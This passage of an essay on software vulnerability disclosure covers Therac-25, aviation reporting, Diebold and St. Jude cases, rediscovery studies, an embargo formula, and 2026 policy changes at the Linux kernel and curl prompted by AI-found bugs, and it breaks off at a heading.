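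That March, AECL, the regulators and all the hospitals met and agreed on a list of repairs in a single day. The repairs AECL eventually made included an independent sensor for the turntable, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had proposed in September 1985. AECL still refused to let the hospitals see its source code.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one bug, because there will always be another. They think the unsafe design mattered more, and that AECL should have kept the hardware protections. Hospitals could not redesign the machine, but they could switch it off, and they needed to know about the other injuries to decide whether to do so. Hager restarted his machine after being told there were no other injuries. If he had known about three earlier burns, he would probably have waited, and the second man in Tyler would not have been treated on it that week.

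AECL's silence was not unusual. Leveson and Turner write that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes it hard to learn about serious engineering mistakes of any kind. A company that admits its accidents while its competitors conceal theirs may lose customers to a worse product. They suggest requiring every manufacturer to give users the same information, which would remove much of that disadvantage. At the time, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

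### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation had already had an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

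The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked the space agency NASA to run it. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it recognised that they would hesitate to confess to it. NASA has run the system since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the procedure:

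1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. Reporting is voluntary.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it.
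3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, deletes its own record of the name and eventually destroys the original report.
4. The most useful accounts go into a public database without identifying details. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

People who file reports get some protection in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that the report went to NASA within ten days, which is why NASA sends back the part with the pilot's name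 on it. A separate regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports themselves as evidence, except for accidents and crimes.

So the system keeps the reporter's identity secret and makes the lesson public. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, credits the finder and delays publishing the details. Each hides the information that would do harm if it got out. An attacker can use the details of a vulnerability, but nobody can use a report of a misheard clearance to bring down an aircraft. The person who misheard it, however, could lose a licence or a job, and without anonymity would have good reason to say nothing.

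Excluding accidents also makes sense, since investigators will find out about a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. The system is meant for events that leave no wreckage, like the United crew's narrow escape. Borger's blown fuses were events of this kind, but radiation therapy had no similar system, and he understood them only after people had died in Tyler.

The volume of reports suggests that people in aviation trust the system. It received about 400 reports a month at first. According to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. Analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on the alerts, but some have prompted action. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" marking pavement closed to aircraft.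 After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It is hard to tell how many lives this has saved, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same fifty years. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The reports also cannot show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because a rise may only mean that more people are reporting it. Money has limited the system too. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported some years ago that analysts fully processed only about 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997. The best evidence for the system is the individual cases in which someone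 removed a specific hazard after it was reported.

### Diebold's voting machines

The case for secrecy is stronger when a fault could also help an attacker. In 2003 Bev Harris, a writer investigating electronic voting, was looking through an old company website when she found about 40,000 files belonging to Diebold, which made voting machines. The files, which included source code, were on an unprotected server. Harris (2004), in *Black Box Voting*, called them the company's "crown jewels".

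Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, studied nearly 50,000 lines of the code that ran Diebold's AccuVote-TS, a touch-screen voting machine that kept no paper record of each vote. Diebold's systems were in use in 37 states. Poll workers gave each voter a smartcard, which the machine cancelled after one vote. But a voter could program a homemade card that the machine would accept as genuine, and so vote many times. The machine also saved votes in the order in which people cast them, so a poll worker who noted the order in which people voted could later work out how each person had voted.

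The machine encrypted its stored votes with a single key that the programmers had written into the source code and had not changed since at least 1998. This broke Kerckhoffs's rule, because anyone who obtained one copy of the program also had the key to every machine that ran it. Another computer scientist, Doug Jones, reported that the vendor might have known about the problem since 1997.

Kohno and colleagues concluded that a voter or other outsider could have discovered and carried out even the most serious of the outsider attacks without seeing the leaked code. They had an interest in saying so, since they were publishing the attacks. But a voter could examine a smartcard without the code, so the conclusion is plausible at least for the smartcard attack.

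Diebold replied within two days of the first version of the analysis. In its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003), the company objected that the researchers had tested an old version of the software on an ordinary computer connected to the Internet. It said that its real machines had no such connection and that official results travelled on memory cards locked inside them. It added that tampering would have to get past outside testers, poll workers and observers from several parties. These were reasonable points about some of the network attacks, because an election depends on procedures as well as software. According to Kohno and colleagues, outside firms hired by Maryland and Ohio to examine the machine nevertheless confirmed the findings and showed that many of the problems remained in newer versions. In a mock election, one team altered smartcards so that a voter could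 vote more than once.

Diebold also tried to suppress some of the evidence. After somebody posted an archive of its employees' emails, some of which acknowledged problems with the machines, the company sent Internet providers copyright notices demanding that they take down copies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Holds Diebold Liable for Misleading DMCA Takedown Notices* (2004) describes how two college students and an Internet provider sued over the notices and won. Diebold reportedly paid $125,000.

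The state of Maryland also kept secrets, blacking out two thirds of the first report it commissioned. In 2006 another researcher, Harri Hursti, found a worse flaw that let anyone with simple tools and a few minutes alone with a machine replace its software. Rubin and Felten (2006), in *Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws*, pointed out that none of the published studies had found this flaw. The Maryland report might have, but nobody outside the state government and its contractor could check. If it did, officials elsewhere lost more than two years of preparation time and learned of the flaw in the middle of the primary elections.

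Yet Hursti left some details out of his own report, and Rubin and Felten, who knew most of them, did not publish them either. Election officials could not trust a normal software update to repair an infected machine, because the malicious software could fake the installation. They could only lock the machines away, watch them closely and keep paper ballots ready. For that, they needed to know that the flaw existed and what it allowed, but not how to exploit it. Schneier had made a similar exception in 2001 for critical systems that are hard to fix.

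Certification makes such systems slower to fix. In Computerwoche's *E-voting systems hacker sees security issues*, Diebold said that it had every security improvement tested and certified before customers received it. Such a company cannot release a patch overnight, as Smallpic's maintainer can, and it must spend time and money on each change. That is a good reason to give it a longer deadline, but not to leave its customers uninformed while they wait.

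Diebold's appeal to trade secrets was less convincing. When North Carolina required vendors to deposit all their source code with a third party, Diebold's lawyer argued that the company could not legally comply. This may have been a real difficulty, because the machines contained other companies' software, including Microsoft's Windows CE. But the difficulty was with handing over a whole program, and a researcher can describe a flaw without publishing the code around it, as Project Zero regularly does for Apple's products.

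### St. Jude's heart devices

The security firm MedSec examined pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from several large manufacturers and judged St. Jude Medical's to be far less secure than the others. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, a short seller, which profits when the shares it bets against fall. On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters announced both the flaws and its bet against St. Jude. The shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

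St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" and complained that it had not been able to review a detailed account first. It sued both firms, accusing them of a scheme to manipulate its share price. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reported that a University of Michigan team thought the evidence did not prove that the flaws existed. Other outside experts then tested the devices, and one of them, the cryptographer Matthew Green, wrote in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that they had validated some of the findings.

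In January 2017, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data from a St. Jude heart implant to the patient's doctor (Mezher, 2017, *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). A highly skilled attacker could use them to take control of the implant. The department rated the danger at 8.9 out of 10, but neither agency knew of any attacks. St. Jude released a patch the same day for the flaws that the FDA considered most dangerous and left others for later. In April, the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, partly because the company had not fully dealt with the security problems. Abbott eventually settled with Muddy Waters and issued a second patch.

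Muddy Waters was right that the devices had serious flaws, though it had an obvious motive to exaggerate. The way it published them is harder to defend, because patients spent four and a half months knowing that their implants might be vulnerable, with no patch to install. Coordinated disclosure would have given St. Jude that time to work on a patch in private, with a deadline to discourage delay. It would also have made the short sale less profitable, since investors have less to fear when a company announces a flaw and its fix together.

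The alarm could itself have hurt people. A patient who refused an implant because of the report, or had one removed, might have died of the condition it was meant to treat. Doctors had implanted St. Jude's devices in hundreds of thousands of patients, many of whom faced much greater danger from their own hearts than from a hacker, and the FDA said the devices' benefits far outweighed the security risk. Once the patch was ready, the FDA told patients to leave their transmitters switched on, because the transmitters delivered the patch.

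Manufacturers can fairly ask for time to prepare that kind of advice. But hospitals using AECL's machines received instructions without the reason for them, so they could not judge whether to keep treating patients.

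## When does keeping a flaw secret protect users?

Patients with St. Jude implants heard about a danger months before a patch existed. Hospitals with a Therac-25 needed to hear about its dangers immediately, because they could stop using the machine. No single rule about secrecy would have suited both cases, because the right choice depends on several facts about the flaw and the people exposed to it. Smallpic's missing check can illustrate these facts.

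Keeping the flaw secret protects the websites that run Smallpic only until an attacker finds it independently. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and the sooner it is likely to happen, the less secrecy protects the websites. Whether a fix exists also matters. Smallpic can be repaired with three lines of code, but if it couldn't be repaired, publishing the flaw would mainly inform attackers, unless the websites could stop using the program. If there is a fix, publication does more good when users install it within days than when they take a year.

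How much publication helps an attacker depends on what it contains. An unskilled person can use a finished exploit the same day, while a notice that old versions are unsafe leaves the attacker to work out why. The harm from one attack also varies, from a defaced personal web page to a death.

### "Loose lips sink ships"

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, noticed that two groups of experts had opposite sayings about secrecy. Computer security specialists said that there is "no security through obscurity", and soldiers said that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told the Full Disclosure mailing list that he had written an article about this clash. The article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The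 answers give four cases, which Swire named after the people or practices they fit best:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the military case, such as the route of a troop convoy, secrecy helps because an enemy can use the information and the public can't improve it. Supporters of open source assume that attackers will learn little from disclosure that they couldn't find out anyway, and that other programmers will find and fix mistakes. When disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, it makes sense to tell only selected defenders. Linux distributors share the details of flaws on a private list for this reason, since both they and attackers need those details.

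Swire then asked why software so often differs from a convoy. If a fort hides a pit under leaves, the pit works well against the first attacker, but the second has seen what happened and walks around it. Hiding a defence works best when attacks are few, when attackers learn little from each one and don't talk to each other, and when defenders can change the defence between attacks. Software on general sale meets none of these conditions. An attacker can install a copy at home, try a million inputs without anybody noticing, and post the one that works. Secrecy protects a heart implant somewhat better, because fewer people can get one to practise on.

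Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised Swire's paper but called its model "semi-mathematical", because Swire ranked each factor as high or low without giving numbers. A developer can use the model to identify the kind of secret that is likely to last, but not to decide whether to keep one for a week or a year.

Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not differ in principle. He pointed out that you would notice if somebody stole your chair, but you might not notice if somebody broke into your computer. This doesn't undermine Swire's list of factors, but it does mean that a developer who keeps a flaw secret may get no warning when attackers find it, and may go on keeping the secret after it has stopped protecting anyone.

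### Rescorla's case for saying nothing

Rescorla went further than other critics of disclosure. He doubted that researchers should report ordinary flaws at all, even privately to a vendor who would publish them only with a patch. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he asks the reader to imagine being the first person to find a flaw in a popular program.

If you report the flaw, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from it, and they attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If you say nothing, there may be no cost, because perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw. But there is some probability, p_r, that an attacker will. The attacker then exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the vendor has to publish a patch anyway. Users then suffer C_pub as well. So reporting the flaw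 reduces the expected harm only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do as much harm as the public ones, reporting is worthwhile only if p_r is above 50%. If they would do a quarter as much, p_r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla thought both p_r and C_priv were small. He suspected that programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, and he cited an estimate that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. Even if somebody would eventually find every flaw, he argued, silence could still be better because it postpones the harm, and economists usually give future harm less weight than present harm. If harm counts 3% less for each year it is delayed, secret attacks would have to add about 12% to the harm from public ones before reporting the flaw became the better choice.

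His argument had limits, most of which he stated. It did not cover research into new kinds of flaw, or flaws that attackers were already using, where a patch brings an immediate benefit. It also depended on people installing patches slowly. Rescorla wrote that wider use of automatic updates would lower C_pub and make disclosure more attractive. Many browsers and phones now update themselves, so this part of his case is weaker than it was in 2004.

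Rescorla also saw that a vendor might avoid the dilemma by including the fix in a routine update without mentioning the flaw. This would protect users without alerting attackers. Open source projects can hardly do this, because their fixes are public. That gives closed software an advantage, although Rescorla had heard persistent rumours that attackers took its updates apart to see what had changed.

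Readers of a cryptography mailing list disputed Rescorla's two main assumptions. Birger Tödtmann argued that an attacker with a secret flaw could release a worm like Code Red before any patch existed, instead of using the flaw quietly by hand. That would make C_priv enormous. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla answered that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

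### How often do people find the same flaw?

Three later studies measured rediscovery. All three cover a time before AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers, when people searched with much simpler automatic tools.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws credited to more than one finder, then checked with the finders or in their published reports that they had worked separately. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, obtained the records of a private group that develops exploits for zero-days, which are flaws for which nobody has released a patch. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four open source projects.

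| Flaws studied | Number | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 182 | 7.7% before the patch |
| Private exploit collection, 2002–2016 | 207 | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% in 14 years |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% before the patch |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% before the patch |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% before the patch |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% before the patch |

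Ozment's 14 rediscovered flaws showed that Rescorla could not treat p_r as negligible. Ozment also explained that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and because, when somebody describes a new kind of mistake, others look for it in the programs they know. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries, which would have made Smallpic an obvious next place to look.

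Herr and colleagues originally reported a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20%, in a version of their work that Herr and Schneier (2017) summarised in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. They then discovered that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automatic testing system. Removing these lowered the overall rate to 12.7%. Other errors make the rate too low. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two independent finders, so the project's 3.5% rate omits that rediscovery.

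The RAND figures look much lower than the others for several reasons. The private group was looking for flaws that would stay useful, perhaps in places where fewer people search. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public, while Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the vendor, including one from the vendor's own staff. The figures also cover different periods. Hardly anyone reports a flaw after its patch is out, so the "before the patch" figures cover the time each vendor took to release one, which ranged from 43 days to more than two years for Ozment's 14 flaws.

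The RAND team's figure of 5.76% also depends on the choice of statistic. It is the median of the rates for successive one-year periods. For 30-day periods the median was zero, because most months contained no rediscovery. The team's other main result implies a higher rate. Using the 127 exploits with a known history, they estimated that an exploit survives for an average of 6.9 years before somebody makes its flaw public. If the risk is constant, that works out at about 14% a year, more than double the headline rate and much closer to the results for Chrome and Firefox.

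RAND's records suggest that open code makes little difference to how long a flaw stays secret. Exploits for open source programs had a life expectancy of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for closed programs, a difference well within the margin of error. The records also suggest how much time a published exploit saves an attacker, since the group's own specialists typically needed 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw.

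None of these studies measured how often attackers find the same flaw and tell nobody, which is what a developer keeping a flaw secret most wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about the RAND study, and it also applies to the other two. Friendly researchers' reports serve as a substitute for data on attackers' discoveries, but nobody knows how good a substitute they are.

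### A worked example

Even rough rates allow a comparison between secrecy and publication. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that attackers independently find a certain flaw at a rate of r per year, with the same risk at every moment, and that the developer keeps it secret for T years without fixing it. The chance that no attacker has found it after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives the average time for which the secret protects users, (1 − e^(−rT))/r. For the rest of the period they are exposed to an attacker who knows about the flaw, so

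expected exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

With RAND's headline rate, r is about 0.06, so five years of secrecy protects users for 4.32 years on average and leaves them exposed for 0.68. If the developer publishes instead, we assume that every attacker learns of the flaw at once and that users stay exposed until they have a patch.

| Choice | Years of exposure in five years |
|---|---|
| Secrecy, no fix, r = 0.06 | 0.68 |
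| Secrecy, no fix, r = 0.145 (from RAND's 6.9-year average) | 1.44 |
| Publication, users patched in three months | 0.25 |
| Publication, no fix possible | 5.00 |

When a fix is possible and users install it promptly, publication protects them better than secrecy. For secrecy to match it over five years, r would have to be about 0.02, a third of the lowest yearly rate in the studies. But if users took more than about eight months to install the patch, five years of secrecy at r = 0.06 would leave them less exposed than publication.

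When a flaw can't be fixed, as with some flaws in AI models, keeping it secret protects users better than publishing it, however quickly others would rediscover it, because publication exposes users for the whole five years. This assumes that users can do nothing to protect themselves, which was not true of the hospitals that used the Therac-25.

The formula measures time, not harm. A few attackers with a secret may do less damage in a month than thousands with a published exploit. If they did about a third as much damage per month, 0.68 years of secret attacks would be roughly as bad as 0.25 years of public ones. Rescorla makes the same comparison between C_priv and C_pub. For a fault that can kill, a developer also has to consider how bad a single attack could be, however short the exposure.

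An embargo is a different kind of secrecy because the developer uses the time to prepare a patch. For a 90-day embargo, T is 0.25. At r = 0.06, the secret protects users for about 99% of the period, and their expected exposure is roughly 16 hours. At r = 12, when attackers need only a month on average to find the flaw, it protects them for about 32% of the period, or 29 days. At that rate, a two-week embargo would protect users for 80% of the time and a one-week embargo for 89%, provided that the developer could finish the patch by then.

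Before 2026, nobody had measured a rediscovery rate near 12 a year. In Chrome, a second finder reported 6.9% of the flaws within a month of the first report, a rate of about 0.86 a year during that month. If attackers had rediscovered flaws at that rate for the full 90 days, the embargo would still have protected users for about 90% of that time. A 90-day embargo was a reasonable compromise under those conditions, but rediscovery has since become much faster.

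### What the formula leaves out

The constant rate is a simplification. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly because counting stopped when the patch came out. But it also fits Ozment's explanation, since people who use the same new tool or technique will find the same flaws at about the same time. A flaw just found with a popular tool is therefore less safe to keep secret than one an expert found by an unusual method, even if the two are equally dangerous.

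Whether secrecy protects users also depends on who is attacking. An intelligence agency may find in a week a flaw that an ordinary criminal would never find, so keeping it secret can protect a shop's website but not an embassy.

The formula covers only independent discovery, but secrets also leak. Whoever broke into the vendor-sec mailing list in 2011 could read about flaws without having to find them. If a leak is equally likely at any time, its yearly rate can be added to r. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is 0.06 a year and so many people know the secret that leaks occur at a rate of 1 a year. A 90-day embargo then protects users for about 88% of the period, compared with 99% if there were no leaks. Each additional person who hears about the flaw may help repair it but could also leak it.

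The formula treats each flaw separately, but publishing one can lead people to others. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody discloses a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code for more. Defenders may then fix a whole group of related mistakes, or attackers may find them first.

Its most serious omission is the vendor's behavior. It takes T as given, but in practice T grows when the vendor is under no pressure. Ozment describes a model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which the vendor reacts to the disclosure policy. They found that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy was best for society, and that the deadline should be shorter than the vendor would like. In another model Ozment describes, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software.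 They found that when several vendors share a flaw, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

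## Why are some open source projects giving up secret bug reports?

In 2026, AI tools shortened the time an embargo protects users. People with little experience could ask an AI model to search a program for flaws, and many ran similar models over the same code and found the same bugs. Repairs didn't speed up to match, because a maintainer still had to check each report and review and test a patch. The developers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the Internet, responded by moving much of their security work into the open.

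### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to figures from longtime maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports were sound, but many were duplicates. Because the list was private, reporters couldn't check whether someone had already reported a bug, and maintainers spent their time directing them to fixes merged weeks earlier.

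In early May Tarreau proposed new documentation to explain which bugs belonged on the private list. Torvalds wanted to go further and treat every security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026) quotes and answers Torvalds's reasons in *Documentation*. Torvalds argued that a private list exists only to keep bugs secret until there is a fix. If someone finds a bug with ordinary AI tools, without special hardware or the resources of a state, other people can find it the same way, so there is no secret to keep. Secrecy also makes the bug harder to fix, since fewer people can work on it.

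Tarreau agreed with nearly all of this, calling it "only 99.9% true". He knew from using such tools that the results depended on how a person worked with them and even more on luck. A researcher who had guided a model for a long time might have found something nobody else had. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases but could not think how to word it, because most reporters believed they had done something exceptional. He had seen up to three reports of the same bug within two days.

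The rule the developers adopted has no such exception and applies however dangerous the bug is. Anyone who uses AI to identify a bug in the Linux kernel must treat it as public, according to the kernel's documentation, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Reporters must still withhold the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) and say only that they have one. For bugs found without AI, the kernel's developers allow up to seven days of secrecy once a fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that others can test and distribute the fix.

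If attackers also took two days on average to find a flaw, a week's embargo would protect users for only about two days under the embargo formula. But Tarreau's duplicates came from people who reported what they found, and he gave no figure for the bugs that only one person reported. The duplicates are good evidence that rediscovery is now common, but weaker evidence of how quickly attackers find the same bugs.

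Joshua Peisach (2026), in the same *Documentation* thread, objected that publishing a bug, even one anyone could find, draws the attention of people who would never have looked for it. His example was Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that became public under its own name and web address before there was a patch. Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program contains a limited number of bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, sided with Torvalds after weeks of duplicate reports, but agreed that publishing a full reproducer was "not good".

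The developers rewrote the instructions later in the year. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the rewritten version, which partly meets Peisach's concern. A reporter who finds a bug with AI posts the fix on the public lists, where other developers and automatic systems can test it, along with a description of the fix that leaves out how to exploit the bug. The reporter sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers.

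This still gives attackers a lot of information, because they can work out the flaw from the patch, as they could with Smallpic's. Holding back the reproducer protects users only until an attacker builds a working exploit. Building one typically took the specialists in the RAND study 22 days, but by the summer of 2026 an AI model could sometimes do it in a minute.

### Ten minutes after a fix

Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker request files from outside the folder a website is meant to share. The person who found it had used Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a fix publicly, without announcing it, so that others could review it. Normally the review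 would take a few days, with a release within a week or two. Within about ten minutes of posting the fix, he saw requests that matched the flaw arriving at his own web server.

The timing suggests that somebody had set up a program to watch public code for security fixes. The timing isn't proof, because path traversal is an old attack that automatic scanners try on web servers all the time. Madhavapeddy did not report how many such requests his server had received in the days before.

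His other experiment is more convincing. An AI agent given only a rough idea of the bug took less than a minute to write an exploit that worked against a test server. So an attacker might not need to see the patch. A question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch of the code could be enough.

Madhavapeddy supported this with figures from other people's reports. One of these, *M-Trends 2026*, an annual security report from Google, gives an average "time to exploit" of minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The average was about 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024.

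The decline was nearly complete before the models that worried Madhavapeddy existed, so AI tools can't be its main cause. The average also covers only flaws known to have been attacked, and many flaws never are. A few secret attacks that began months before a patch could make the average negative, even if most attackers still waited for the patch. The average does show that attackers often know about the flaws they use before the public does, but it doesn't show that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its patch.

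Madhavapeddy also cites two cases from the security company Sysdig. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its developers published a warning, although nobody had published an exploit. The first attempt on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came after 20 hours. He was looking for quick attacks, so these cases show how fast attackers can act, but not how fast they usually do.

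An older experiment by Fang and colleagues, which he also cites, measured how much a public description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. They tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the descriptions and only one without them. The sample is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap is wide, and it counts against the idea that publication makes no difference once attackers have AI.

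### curl's rule

The curl project decides which vulnerability reports to keep private based on the severity of the flaw, regardless of how the reporter found it. Since 26 October 2026, it has required people to report low and medium severity vulnerabilities in its public list of bugs. Reports of high and critical ones stay private until the project releases a fix. A low severity flaw is very hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited, and a medium one usually needs something else to go wrong before it does serious harm. Curl's disclosure policy defines a critical flaw as one that lets a stranger easily take over a computer in a common configuration.

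Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, gave a different reason from Torvalds's. His was that the maintainers were overwhelmed, not that the minor flaws were already known. Earlier in the year, the project had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites everyone to comment on each report, question the severity that the maintainers assign and help with the fix. He expected no less work overall, but he thought outsiders would share it and spot related mistakes before a release. Until then, researchers with AI tools had been finding the gaps in curl's fixes only after each announcement.

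Stenberg admitted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, which is bad for curl's users, but said the project saw no way to avoid this. Over the previous few years more than 90% of reports had turned out to be below high severity, so the rule makes most of the work public while keeping the worst flaws secret. A flaw and its fix are visible in curl's own files at once, but the project delays the official CVE entry, which security tools pick up automatically, until the next release, perhaps several weeks later.

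The first large test came on 5 November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reports at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes how he posted them publicly over several days and the maintainers assessed them all. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

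Handling these 45 reports in public did users very little harm. Embargoing them all would have meant working in secret on 36 bugs that posed no security risk. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so somewhat more of the reports would probably have qualified under the old one. It is less clear whether outsiders will do much of the work, because Stenberg credits curl's own maintainers with the first verdicts, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

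curl had faced the other kind of flaw in September. An Anthropic researcher reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run commands on the computer of somebody uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high, kept it private and released the fix two weeks sooner than they had planned.

### What secrecy costs maintainers

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, once taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment. Maintainers could ignore an ordinary complaint, but they owed anyone who reported a vulnerability a prompt answer and public credit. In return, the reporter gave them a rare insight and kept it confidential while they prepared a fix. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that both the insight and the confidentiality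 have lost their value. Maintainers can get much the same findings by running an AI model on their own code. Attackers can do this too, so a reporter's silence protects users less.

In Valsorda's view, the scarce resource is now the time needed to work out which findings are real. He thought attackers probably had the same problem. Their version is easier, though, because they can stop at the first flaw that works, while a maintainer has to check every credible report. Valsorda conceded in a footnote that not everyone could yet run the most capable models, but he expected freely available ones to catch up within one to three months.

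*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) puts more weight on the work of keeping secrets. Maintainers can't fix an embargoed flaw in their public code repository, because the fix would be visible there, so they also can't use the repository's automatic tests or ask their usual reviewers for help. They have to remember who knows about which flaw, and most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of the many steps. Large companies employ teams for this and still make mistakes. Volunteers now do it dozens of times a month in their evenings, so Bressers tells them they can refuse. He says his predictions about the effects are speculation, and he accepts that a critical flaw left in a public list for months might help attackers.

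Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open source projects, had raised the same problem on the oss-security list in April. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) writes that the flood of private reports was causing more accidental leaks, some before distributors had enough warning. The projects' developers had also come to rely on public AI services to write fixes, even for flaws that were meant to be secret. He worried that the services would learn about the flaws from these conversations and reveal them to other users.

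Stanley's colleagues told him that new data took about six months to reach a public model, far longer than any embargo he allowed. So if two people find the same flaw in the same week, it is more likely that they used similar tools. His colleagues also said that AI searches cost money. Claiming that anyone can repeat one therefore amounts to claiming that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

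Greg Dahlman (2026) drew a practical distinction from this in the same discussion. A flaw that somebody found with a small free model on a home computer is hardly secret, but one that Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find may stay secret for a while. The kernel's rule treats both as public. Dahlman also doubted that ending embargoes would reduce anyone's workload. He argued that AI had made flaws quicker to find but not equally quick to fix, and that maintainers who had to respond to each one in public would lose time to interruptions.

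### Red Hat's defence of coordination

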